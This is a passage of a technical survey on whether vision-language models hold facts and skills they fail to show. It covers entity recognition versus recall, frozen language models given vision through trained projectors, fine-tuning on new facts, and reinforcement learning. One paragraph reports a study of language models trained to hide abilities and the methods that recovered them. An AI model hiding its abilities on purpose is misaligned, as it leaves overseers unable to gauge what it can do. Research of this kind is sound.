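Thirteen of the 14 VLMs improved, and the average gain for all 14 was 7.8 points. When the entity's name was given, the average gain was 3.9 points, so about half of the improvement may come from the general benefit of writing before answering. The prompt contained no facts about the entity, so any fact the model used came from its weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured responses. A model may therefore not benefit from this prompt even when it has the fact.

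Late recognition doesn't explain all of these gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognises entities early and had a gap of only two points, yet it gained 15 points. The prompt also asked for a description and background knowledge, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

Experiments on language models suggest why the extra writing helps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before answering with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. This raised accuracy on one set of factual questions to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. A single repetition helped less, so the model benefited from the additional computation. The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model a short list of related facts from its earlier reasoning,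 with statements of the answer removed. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning.

With this method, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. A wrong name could similarly mislead a VLM. If it writes "Forbidden City" for a picture of the Mukden Palace, it will then recall facts about the wrong building.

### How often each step fails

Vo and colleagues measured how often each step fails in four VLMs with 7 to 12 billion weights: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 questions about plants and animals photographed for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations. Each model went through the same decision tree:

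1. The model takes the same yes/no name check as for the Mukden Palace, with false names of the same type, such as three other insects. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
2. If it passes, it gets the original question with the picture. A correct answer counts as a success.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the entity's name in it and the picture still in place. A correct answer now gets the label "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one gets "unknown fact".

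A fifth label covers the pictures that Vo and colleagues degraded on purpose, so its share doesn't measure how often ordinary pictures are too poor in quality. The table shows the lowest and highest shares among the four models.

| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4% to 26.4% | 9.2% to 22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7% to 63.8% | 36.8% to 37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0% to 21.3% | 14.4% to 21.0% |
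| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

In both datasets, the most common kind of failure persisted after the question named the entity. These ranges imply that when a model recognised the entity but answered wrongly, naming the entity fixed between 17% and 30% of the errors on iNaturalist and between 28% and 36% on PopVQA. The success rates are low partly because Vo and colleagues had removed every question that any of the four models could answer without the picture.

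Newer models that reason before answering show a very different pattern. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, with 9 to 30 billion weights, on 1,257 questions from another dataset, ViQuAE. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the entity for something else. Replacing the picture with the entity's name corrected 84.9% of those, or about 65% of all errors.

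The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Models that reason usually name the entity on their own, so they may already avoid many of the recall failures that Vo and colleagues counted. They may also know more facts. And the recognition tests differ in difficulty, because saying yes to "Is this the Mukden Palace?" is easier than producing the name. Nobody has run both tests on the same models and questions, so we can't say how much each difference matters.

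Recognition can itself be a latent ability. Min and colleagues took entities that a model identified in some but not all of eight attempts. They interrupted a failed attempt just before the model first proposed a wrong name and inserted a distinguishing visual detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture added only 2.1 points. A stronger model that had been given the correct answer chose the details, so the gain shows what the tested models could do with a good clue but doesn't show that they could find one themselves.

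Min and colleagues then used LoRA to train two Qwen3.5 models to mention such details, without changing the encoder. Recognition improved by about 2 points on entities that weren't in the training data. Accuracy on factual questions rose by 2.0 points in one model and 1.6 in the other, although the training included no such questions.

### A missing fact or a failure to recall it?

Vo and colleagues' labels can be wrong in both directions. Some "unrecallable" facts may be facts the model never had, because a model given the name may guess the answer from it. For example, one of their PopVQA questions asks which country the Gerasimov Institute of Cinematography is in, and a model that had never encountered the institute could guess Russia from the surname. The test with a blank picture wouldn't remove this question, because that test doesn't reveal the name.

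The opposite error, where a model has stored a fact that was labelled unknown, is probably more common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test on 13 language models. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the statement or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four further questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse (for example, which band first played at a certain club, instead of where the band first played).

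The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. With reasoning, these models answered correctly on 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and on at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This gap suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts rather than guess.

Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of them, almost as many as from popular pages (99.5%). But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. A model that gets a rare fact wrong may therefore still have it stored in its weights.

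This applies less to the small VLMs that Vo and colleagues tested. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that Calderon and colleagues could not find in the model fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Models with 7 to 12 billion weights probably lack many facts about obscure insects and plants. The "unknown fact" shares are best read as upper limits on how often a fact is missing, since reasoning or more context would probably recover some of those facts.

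A model's internal vectors hardly help to tell unknown facts from unrecallable ones. Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict each decision in the tree from these vectors, taken before the model began to answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards finding the right cases without false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The best probes scored 62.7 at predicting whether a recognised entity would lead to a correct answer, against 29.6 for random guessing. At telling unknown facts from unrecallable ones, the best score was 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing. Even that small difference is uncertain, because another set of probes scored 33.2 on the same decision, far below guessing, and a probe with no useful information should score about as well as guessing.

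Ashok and colleagues report probes that predicted with over 92% accuracy whether a model would answer a question correctly from the picture. This task was easier because the researchers had already removed entities the model couldn't identify and questions it couldn't answer when given the entity's name, so the probes didn't need to distinguish a missing fact from a failed recall.

### When another model supplies the facts

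Vo and colleagues also used their probes to choose a repair for each question. GPT-5 then carried out the repair, and the original VLM, with its weights unchanged, gave the final answer.

| Predicted failure | What GPT-5 did | New information for the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Poor picture | Produced a clearer version of it | Possibly, if GPT-5 filled in lost detail |
| Unknown entity | Named and briefly described the entity | Yes |
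| Unrecallable fact | Put the VLM's own name for the entity into the question | No |
| Unknown fact | Wrote one to three relevant facts | Yes |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points, depending on the model and dataset. On iNaturalist, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 6.3% to 45.6%, and on PopVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 31.5% to 62.3%. But in most of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the largest share of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts. GPT-5 received the question and the VLM's name for the entity, so the facts it wrote could contain the answer, which means this part of the gain isn't elicitation. Supplying facts is still useful, and many systems do it by searching a database, but if the VLM names the wrong entity, the facts will be about the wrong thing.

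Only the third repair clearly tests elicitation, since the name came from the VLM and GPT-5 was told not to add facts. Even its gains are hard to interpret, because the probes could barely separate facts the VLM didn't know from facts it couldn't recall, so many questions probably got the wrong repair. When GPT-5 supplied a fact that the VLM already had, the gain was attributed to that fact, although the name alone might have been enough. Giving each VLM only the name it had produced for the entity, on every question, would show how much of the 31 to 39 points a prompt could have recovered without help from GPT-5.

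## Can a small trained adapter give a frozen language model new visual skills?

Writing an entity's name before answering helps a VLM because words reach the language model in a form its early layers can use. Image vectors often reach it in a form those layers can't use, but training the projector can change that without altering the language model. In a test from October 2026, a projector with about 50 million weights let a text-only language model with 743 billion weights answer many questions about single pictures. The projector helped much less with questions that compare several pictures until the researchers trained it on some of those tasks.

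### A soft prompt that changes with the picture

A soft prompt is the same for every image, while a projector computes new input vectors from each one. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes the projector approach as a kind of prefix-tuning in which the prefix depends on the image.

The image vectors can carry far more information than a fixed soft prompt. Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, which documents a released version of the model in the October test, gives a maximum of 4,096 vectors of 6,144 numbers per picture, or about 25 million numbers. A soft prompt of ten vectors would have 61,440. More importantly, a fixed prompt can contain only what training put there. That might include a description of the task, but not the position of a dog in a new photograph, which the image vectors get from the encoder.

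Training the projector can also change first-layer attention scores that a fixed prefix can't. The score between a question word and a patch is $x_i^\top H x_j$. Retraining the projector replaces the patch vector $x_j$ with a new one, $x'_j$, so the score becomes $x_i^\top H x'_j$ even though $H$ is frozen. Training can therefore turn the least attended patch into the most attended. It also changes what the patch contributes to the layer's output, from $W_V x_j$ to $W_V x'_j$.

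However, the projector in the October test processes each small group of neighbouring patches separately and never receives the question. It can't compare distant parts of a picture, so the encoder or the language model has to do that.

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) showed that how well a small adapter works depends heavily on the image encoder. The adapter was a single linear layer, trained between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model with 6 billion weights. When the model captioned photographs of animals, 59% of its captions named the right animal with CLIP as the encoder. An encoder trained on class labels reached 43%, and BEIT, which had learned from images alone by predicting hidden patches, reached 13%. An encoder with random weights reached 0.4%. BEIT's wrong answers were usually similar animals, so its vectors conveyed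 what the animal looked like but often not enough to name it.

### From Frozen to VILA

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built a system called Frozen, in which they trained an image encoder to turn each picture into two input vectors for a frozen language model with 7 billion weights. They also trained a version in which every picture was black, which amounts to learning a fixed prefix. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% and the black-picture version 26.2%. With four worked examples in the input, the scores were 38.2% and 33.3%. Making the prompt depend on the picture added only 3 to 5 points. Fine-tuning the language model as well lowered Frozen's scores to 24.0% without examples and 29.2% with four.

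In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) got much better results with a larger adapter. They trained a module with 188 million weights to extract 32 vectors, which they call "soft visual prompts", from a frozen encoder's output. The system scored 65.0% on VQAv2 without training on that dataset. Scores improved with a stronger encoder or a stronger language model.

*VILA* (2023), from NVIDIA, tested what a vision-language model loses when its language model stays frozen. Training had two main stages, first on web pages that mix pictures and text, then on instructions about images. Each score below is an average over two question-answering tests and two captioning tests, so it isn't a percentage.

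| Language model | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen in both stages | 13.4 | 37.5 |
| Frozen in the first, trained in the second | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Trained in both stages | 66.8 | 68.8 |

The model with only a trained projector did badly, but four examples nearly tripled its score, so it had some ability that prompting without examples did not bring out. Freezing the language model only in the first stage did not lower the score without examples, but the model then got worse when it was given some. *VILA* also found that image and text vectors were more alike in the deeper layers when the language model had trained in both stages. It concluded that training only the projector aligns the two parts shallowly, and that learning from examples needs deeper alignment. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across three configurations, all of which trained the language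 model in the second stage.

The two studies disagree about fine-tuning the language model, perhaps because they used different training data. Frozen learned from short captions. When *VILA* pretrained on short captions, its language model's score on MMLU, a text-only knowledge test, fell from 46.0% to 28.8%, but it fell only to 40.7% with pretraining on mixed web pages.

Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* that the projector needs only rough preparation when the language model will be trained later. Between 10% and 20% of the usual 558,000 captioned pictures gave most of the benefit. They also calculated a projector from the overall statistics of image and word vectors, without any captioned pictures. It beat the usual projector in three of seven setups and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. The calculated projector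 lagged mainly on reading text in images. But all these scores were measured after the language model had also trained on images, so they don't show that a rough projector is enough for a frozen language model.

A frozen language model can sometimes do as well as a trained one. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) taught three language models to name and describe 3D objects, giving each training method 16 hours on one GPU. Training only the projector usually matched or beat training the projector together with LoRA, partly because it processed about twice as many examples in that time. It also left the language models' other abilities intact, while LoRA lowered one Llama model's score on school mathematics from 87.0% to 0.6%. The tasks were simple, though, and the encoder had already learned to match 3D objects with pictures and captions.

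### Giving GLM-5.2 a visual encoder

The October test, reported in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), used a much larger language model. The team, from the AI company Baseten's Base Labs, joined GLM-5.2, which had no visual ability, to the visual encoder of Kimi K2.6, a VLM from another developer. The encoder has about 400 million weights. The language model and encoder both stayed frozen, and the projector between them had 49.5 million weights, about 0.007% of GLM-5.2's size.

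The researchers started with a copy of Kimi's projector and adjusted it with a linear map fitted to the words both language models share. They then trained it on 131,072 conversations that another VLM had written about pictures. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on 16,384 mathematics problems shown only as pictures of text.

The last step, reinforcement learning, repaired a side effect. The answers in the conversations contained no reasoning, and training the adapter on them often made the language models stop reasoning before they answered. The language models' weights hadn't changed, so the image vectors must have come to act partly as an instruction to answer at once. An adapter can therefore hide an ability as well as bring one out. Lee and colleagues measured the effect in four smaller Qwen3 models. The one with 4 billion weights reasoned on only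 19% of questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 26.5% to 31.9%. The 32-billion model still reasoned on 62% of the questions, and its score hardly changed.

### How much comes from the pictures?

Lee and colleagues ran every test twice, once with the pictures and once without. They also trained a projector for Nemotron-3-Ultra, another large language model, and tested it the same way.

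| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, single-image tasks | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, multi-image tasks | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

Without pictures, GLM-5.2 scored 30 points above guessing on MMMU-Pro, because it could answer many questions from the text and its own knowledge. Adding the pictures raised its score by 14.5 points, which is a fairer measure of the adapter's contribution than the total score of 56.8%. On the easier MMMU, pictures helped most when they contained numbers that the question didn't repeat. Accuracy in accounting, for example, rose from 36.7% to 56.7%.

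A later version, GLM-5.3, depended on the pictures even more, scoring 62.9% with them and 41.9% without. Moderate changes in noise, brightness or colour made no clear difference to its accuracy. Under very heavy noise, accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as with no picture.

BLINK has 14 visual tasks that are hard to answer from text, and scores without the pictures were close to guessing. On the single-image tasks, adding the pictures raised GLM-5.2's score by 9.2 points. The gain was 24.4 points for judging how objects are arranged and 20.2 for judging which of two points is nearer, but only 4.1 for locating an object. The model scored 14.1 points lower with the pictures than without them when comparing how light or dark two surfaces are.

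Scores on the multi-image tasks rose by only 1.8 points. GLM-5.2 gave no usable answer to 44.5% of these questions, and the scoring replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right at the rate expected from chance, GLM-5.2's actual answers were right about 42% of the time, so missing answers account for only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain to the training data, which contained only single pictures, and conclude that comparing pictures doesn't emerge from such training at any model size. That conclusion looks too strong given their own table, where Nemotron gained 8.8 points from the pictures despite giving no usable answer to 30% of the questions. The study describes no multi-picture training for Nemotron either.

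These results only partly match *VILA*'s. GLM-5.2 was weakest with several pictures, and *VILA*'s model also did worse with several pictures when its language model was frozen in only the first stage. But when the language model was frozen in both stages, as GLM-5.2 was throughout, *VILA*'s model did badly even on single pictures, whereas GLM-5.2 clearly gained from them. Lee and colleagues didn't test learning from worked examples or fine-tune GLM-5.2 itself for comparison.

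### Does a larger language model help?

For the Qwen3 models, Lee and colleagues kept the encoder, the projector's design and the training the same and varied only the language model.

| Language model | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, single-image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 43.4% | 52.6% |

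The blind scores stayed flat across these sizes, so the larger models were getting more out of the pictures. All sizes used the same encoder, which means the 4-billion-weight model's wrong answers often reflected its weaker language model rather than missing visual information. Models in this family with more than 14 billion weights showed no further gain on MMMU-Pro.

GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points higher on MMMU-Pro than the best Qwen3 models. We can't attribute the whole gap to size, because its training also differed and its answers could be more than 20 times as long. On the single-image BLINK tasks, it scored slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Basic perception seems to depend less on language model size than answering university-level questions does.

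GLM-5.2 and Nemotron tied on MMMU-Pro, and Lee and colleagues also argue from this that performance has reached a ceiling set by the task. Two similar scores are weak evidence for a ceiling, and GLM-5.3 later scored 6 points higher with the same adapter recipe, though under slightly different test settings.

### A thousand examples of one task

Next, Lee and colleagues trained the projector further on one visual task at a time, with 1,000 examples of each. They kept the encoder and language model frozen. The table shows accuracy on the matching BLINK task.

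| Task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 26.2% | 56.4% | 26.2% | 53.5% |
| Visual similarity | 57.8% | 84.4% | 59.3% | 79.3% |
| Art style | 53.8% | 76.9% | 47.0% | 70.9% |
| Semantic correspondence | 23.7% | 40.3% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| Object localization | 47.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 59.0% |
| Functional correspondence | 23.8% | 33.8% | 19.2% | 16.9% |
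| Relative reflectance | 27.6% | 35.8% | 29.9% | 41.8% |
| Jigsaw | 50.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% | 40.8% | 37.5% |

Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time on the three correspondence tasks, a third of the time on reflectance, and half the time on similarity, art style, localization and jigsaw. Before this training, GLM-5.2 scored close to that on most of these tasks. Afterwards, it matched the same point in two views of a scene more than half the time and usually picked the more similar of two pictures.

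The projector can't have learned to do the matching alone, because it never processes two distant points together. It must have learned to represent each part of the picture in a way that let the frozen components compare them. So the frozen components could already support these skills, although neither the ordinary prompt nor the general adapter training had brought them out. It's unclear which component does the comparing, because Lee and colleagues combined each question's pictures into one image for this test, so the encoder could have compared them before the language model received anything.

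Some of the improvement probably came from general practice with the format. In GLM-5.2, training on one task also raised the average score on the other 13 by 2.5 to 7.4 points, except for training on jigsaw, which left it about the same. But training on visual correspondence raised the score on that task by 30.2 points and the average on the others by only 3.6, so practice with the format can't explain most of the 30.2-point gain.

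The scoring also differed from the main test, where GLM-5.2 could reason at length before answering. Here the researchers took the answer choice to which the model gave the highest probability, so the "before" scores may be too low. Semantic correspondence is the clearest case. It started at 23.7% here, but in the main test the pictures had already raised it 13 points above its blind score. Some of what looks like a new skill might have appeared if the model had been allowed to reason.

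The smaller gains are also uncertain because BLINK averages only about 136 questions per task, so the 5.8-point gain on counting amounts to roughly eight questions. Each training run also used a single random seed. On jigsaw, GLM-5.2 went from 42.4% to 81.6% on held-out examples from the training source but gained only 6 points on BLINK, which suggests that most of what it learned was specific to that source. On functional correspondence, accuracy rose on BLINK but fell slightly on the held-out examples.

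Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, designed these training sets and used them to fine-tune three VLMs with 3 to 4 billion weights, applying LoRA to the language model and freezing the rest. On held-out examples of visual correspondence, the three VLMs reached 87% to 91%, while GLM-5.2 reached 64.0% with its trained projector. The gap was smaller on visual similarity, at 90% to 93% against 84.4%. These VLMs had trained on images from the start, which gave them an advantage, but the results suggest changing the language model's weights helps considerably with matching points. A fixed soft prompt in one of the same VLMs closed only 17% to 60% of the gap between the untrained model and LoRA on three of the tasks.

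### Do the concepts come from the encoder or the language model?

When GLM-5.2 identifies a dog in a picture, the image vectors might already represent a dog, or the language model might infer the dog from simpler features. Lee and colleagues tried to find out which happens by reading the vectors at each of the language model's 78 layers.

A common method, the logit lens, compares a layer's vector directly with the vectors that the last layer uses to choose words, so it may miss a dog that an early layer represents in a different form. By that measure, the patches showing a dog on grass matched "dog" better than "grass" only from the middle layers onward. The researchers therefore used a Jacobian lens, which calculates how a small change at a given layer would affect the final score of the word "dog" and uses the result as the direction to look for. With this lens, the dog patches read as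 "dog" from layer 12. In a stricter test on photographs of dogs and cats, it could tell the two apart from the first layer.

A linear probe on the projector's output could also distinguish an object from its background, scoring 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. The language model's layers added at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and that the language model only translates them into words.

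To test whether the model uses these directions, they added the one for "cat" to the image positions of dog photographs. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the written answers changed to match. Random directions and two other controls worked at most once. The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change hadn't simply scrambled the picture.

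This is good evidence about naming common objects, but it doesn't show that the language model only translates, because answering a question about a chart takes much more than naming what is in it. The Qwen3 results also suggest that the language model does more, since MMMU-Pro scores rose by 13 points between the 4-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models with the same encoder.

Facts and names can also come from the language model. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes an earlier adapter trained on 66,000 pictures. With that adapter, the model correctly named a photograph of Stephen Hawking in 26% of attempts, although "Hawking" never appeared in the adapter's training data. Its most common wrong answers were Einstein, Feynman and Oppenheimer. The image vectors apparently conveyed something close to "famous physicist", and sometimes enough to identify Hawking, but the name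 itself had to come from GLM-5.2's own weights.

The early-concept finding may not apply to other models. When Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, the Jacobian lens detected little in the early layers, and adding a direction changed at most one answer in twelve, even though these models had correctly named the objects in the same pictures. They differ from GLM-5.2 in family, training and size, so the cause of the different results is unknown.

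## When fine-tuning works, was the ability new or already there?

Before GLM-5.2's projector was trained, the frozen model matched points between two photographs no better than chance. After the projector was trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, the model matched them correctly more than half the time. The training may have uncovered that skill or taught part of it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

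Researchers use four kinds of evidence to judge whether fine-tuning added an ability or brought out one the model already had: how few examples the fine-tuning needed, whether the gain carries over to items unlike the training examples, whether the same training works on a network with random weights, and whether the untuned model ever gives the right answer in many attempts. All four can mislead, and most of what researchers know about them comes from text-only language models.

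### Few examples and unfamiliar items

The right answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, so 100 such answers carry at most 200 bits. That may be enough to indicate which of several existing skills to use, but it is rarely enough to specify a complicated new one. If a model improves greatly on new questions after fine-tuning on 100 examples, it probably already had most of the ability. The argument is weaker when the examples include worked solutions, which carry far more information, or when the task follows a simple rule that a model could learn from scratch.

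Transfer means different things for facts and for skills. If training on a list of towns and their countries improves a model's answers about who founded a company, the model must already have known those founders, because the list doesn't mention them. A skill can transfer even when it is new, as when a network learns to sort digits and then sorts sequences it has never seen. Transfer to new images therefore rules out simple memorising, but it doesn't show that the model had the skill before training. Gao and colleagues reported poor transfer after training the encoder, which suggests that the training taught something narrow.

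*The Elicitation Game* provides a cleaner check because it tested elicitation methods on language models trained to hide abilities they were known to have. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models trained to hide it more robustly. So an ability may be present even when every prompt fails, although ordinary VLM failures may differ from deliberate hiding.

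### Learned prefixes as probes

A probe trained on labelled examples has the same problem as fine-tuning, because it may learn the task instead of reading out what the model contains. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried to avoid this by using a learned prefix as the probe. They froze GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and trained prefixes for five language tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech. They repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The table compares the prefix with an ordinary probe, a small two-layer network.

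| Task | Always the commonest label | Prefix, trained GPT-2 | Prefix, random weights | Ordinary probe, trained GPT-2 | Ordinary probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 94.3% | 13.1% | 94.0% | 47.9% |
| Type of name (person, date and so on) | 15.9% | 93.8% | 15.9% | 88.4% | 35.9% |
| Arbitrary tag for each word | 6.6% | 74.5% | 7.7% | 69.6% | 45.7% |

On the first two tasks, the prefix looks like an ideal probe. It worked well on the trained model, but on the random model it learned almost nothing beyond predicting the most common label.

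The last row complicates this. Li and colleagues gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag, which GPT-2 can't have learned in pretraining, and the prefix still predicted 74.5% of the tags correctly. They had expected a good probe to fail on this task. They point out that all the methods did much worse on arbitrary tags when GPT-2 had random weights, so the result depends on the model as well as the probe.

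They could not explain why the prefix did worse than ordinary probes on the random network but as well or better on the trained one. A method that was simply less flexible should do worse on both. They suggest that a prefix works inside the layers, where it can steer a trained model's processing, while the noise in a random network prevents the prefix from learning. Noise can't prevent this on every task, since soft prompts made an untrained transformer nearly optimal at predicting coin flips.

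The arbitrary tags also show that pretraining can help a model beat the random-weights control without teaching it the skill in question. Pretraining probably gave GPT-2 distinctive vectors for different words, and the prefix could attach new labels to them. The control is even weaker for VLMs. A VLM with random weights would fail almost any test about photographs after a thousand examples, so beating it proves little. Training on arbitrary labels is a more demanding control, because it measures how much the same examples can teach a pretrained model.

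### Teaching a language model new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S language model could already produce them, then fine-tuned it on each group. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the facts.

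The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so accuracy on them depends on how well the model uses what it already knew. The table shows test accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the training data, when the model had learned every training example.

| Training facts, by the untuned model's answers | All test facts, best stop | All test facts, 50 passes | Best-known test facts, 50 passes | Unknown test facts, 50 passes |
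|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 3.2% |

Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave the best result, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly improves recall. Training on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes, the model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before.

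The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation in a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned so far. Learning a known fact helped about as much as learning an unknown one hurt. The harm also spread, less strongly, to kinds of questions not in the training set. This may be because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, an explanation from earlier research that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes.

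Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With those replacements, the model answered 56% to 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long it trained.

An evaluator could use this difference in learning speed as a test, recording how quickly a model fits each training example and treating the slow ones as probably new. But this study covers one language model and short factual answers. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet labels did similar damage, lowering its accuracy on questions about the pictured objects. That drop may have another cause, since the researchers didn't sort the labels by whether the model already knew them.

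### A known answer that never appears

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that a model can know an answer yet fail to produce it in many attempts, so 170 wrong answers don't prove that a fact is unknown to the model. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three language models with roughly 8 to 9 billion weights. They also used other questions to train a linear probe that judged from the models' internal vectors whether a proposed answer was right.

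For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list and ranked it with the probe. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe placed the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it and gave it a probability below 1%. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 never answered "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

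The 7.2% are facts that the model holds in some form, but a prompt might not be able to bring them out, because recognising a true answer in a list is easier than recalling it. They do show that repeated sampling can miss latent knowledge.

Sampling can also miss an ability if the model succeeds only rarely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. If 1,000 attempts all fail, $p$ could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). The opposite error, mistaking lucky guesses for ability, is more common in VLM tests because many use multiple choice. On a four-option question, pure guessing gets the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

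### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt's reward is usually compared with the average for its group. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong and the reward is all-or-nothing, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of its groups of eight would contain a correct answer to learn from.

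In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities but adds none. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

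The pattern was the same in a VLM. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on two sets of visual mathematics questions, leaving out multiple choice. The untuned model solved more problems than the tuned one when both had many attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read each model's solutions to eight of the hardest problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for seven of the eight in both cases. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did raise pass@k at every number of attempts, so the measure can detect an expanded ability.

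Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, added a control for response length. Reasoning models must finish within a token limit, so training can raise a score just by making a model finish sooner. Yang compared 20 trained language models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. On problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any test, after subtracting those that only the starting model could solve. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for training to add.

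Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a VLM. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mazes shown as images, with paths of up to five steps, then tested it on paths of up to ten. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, assumes a guesser who knows the path's length and picks one of the four directions at random at each step.

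| Steps in the path | Untuned, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Untuned, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts | Random moves, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17.0% | 100% | 98% |
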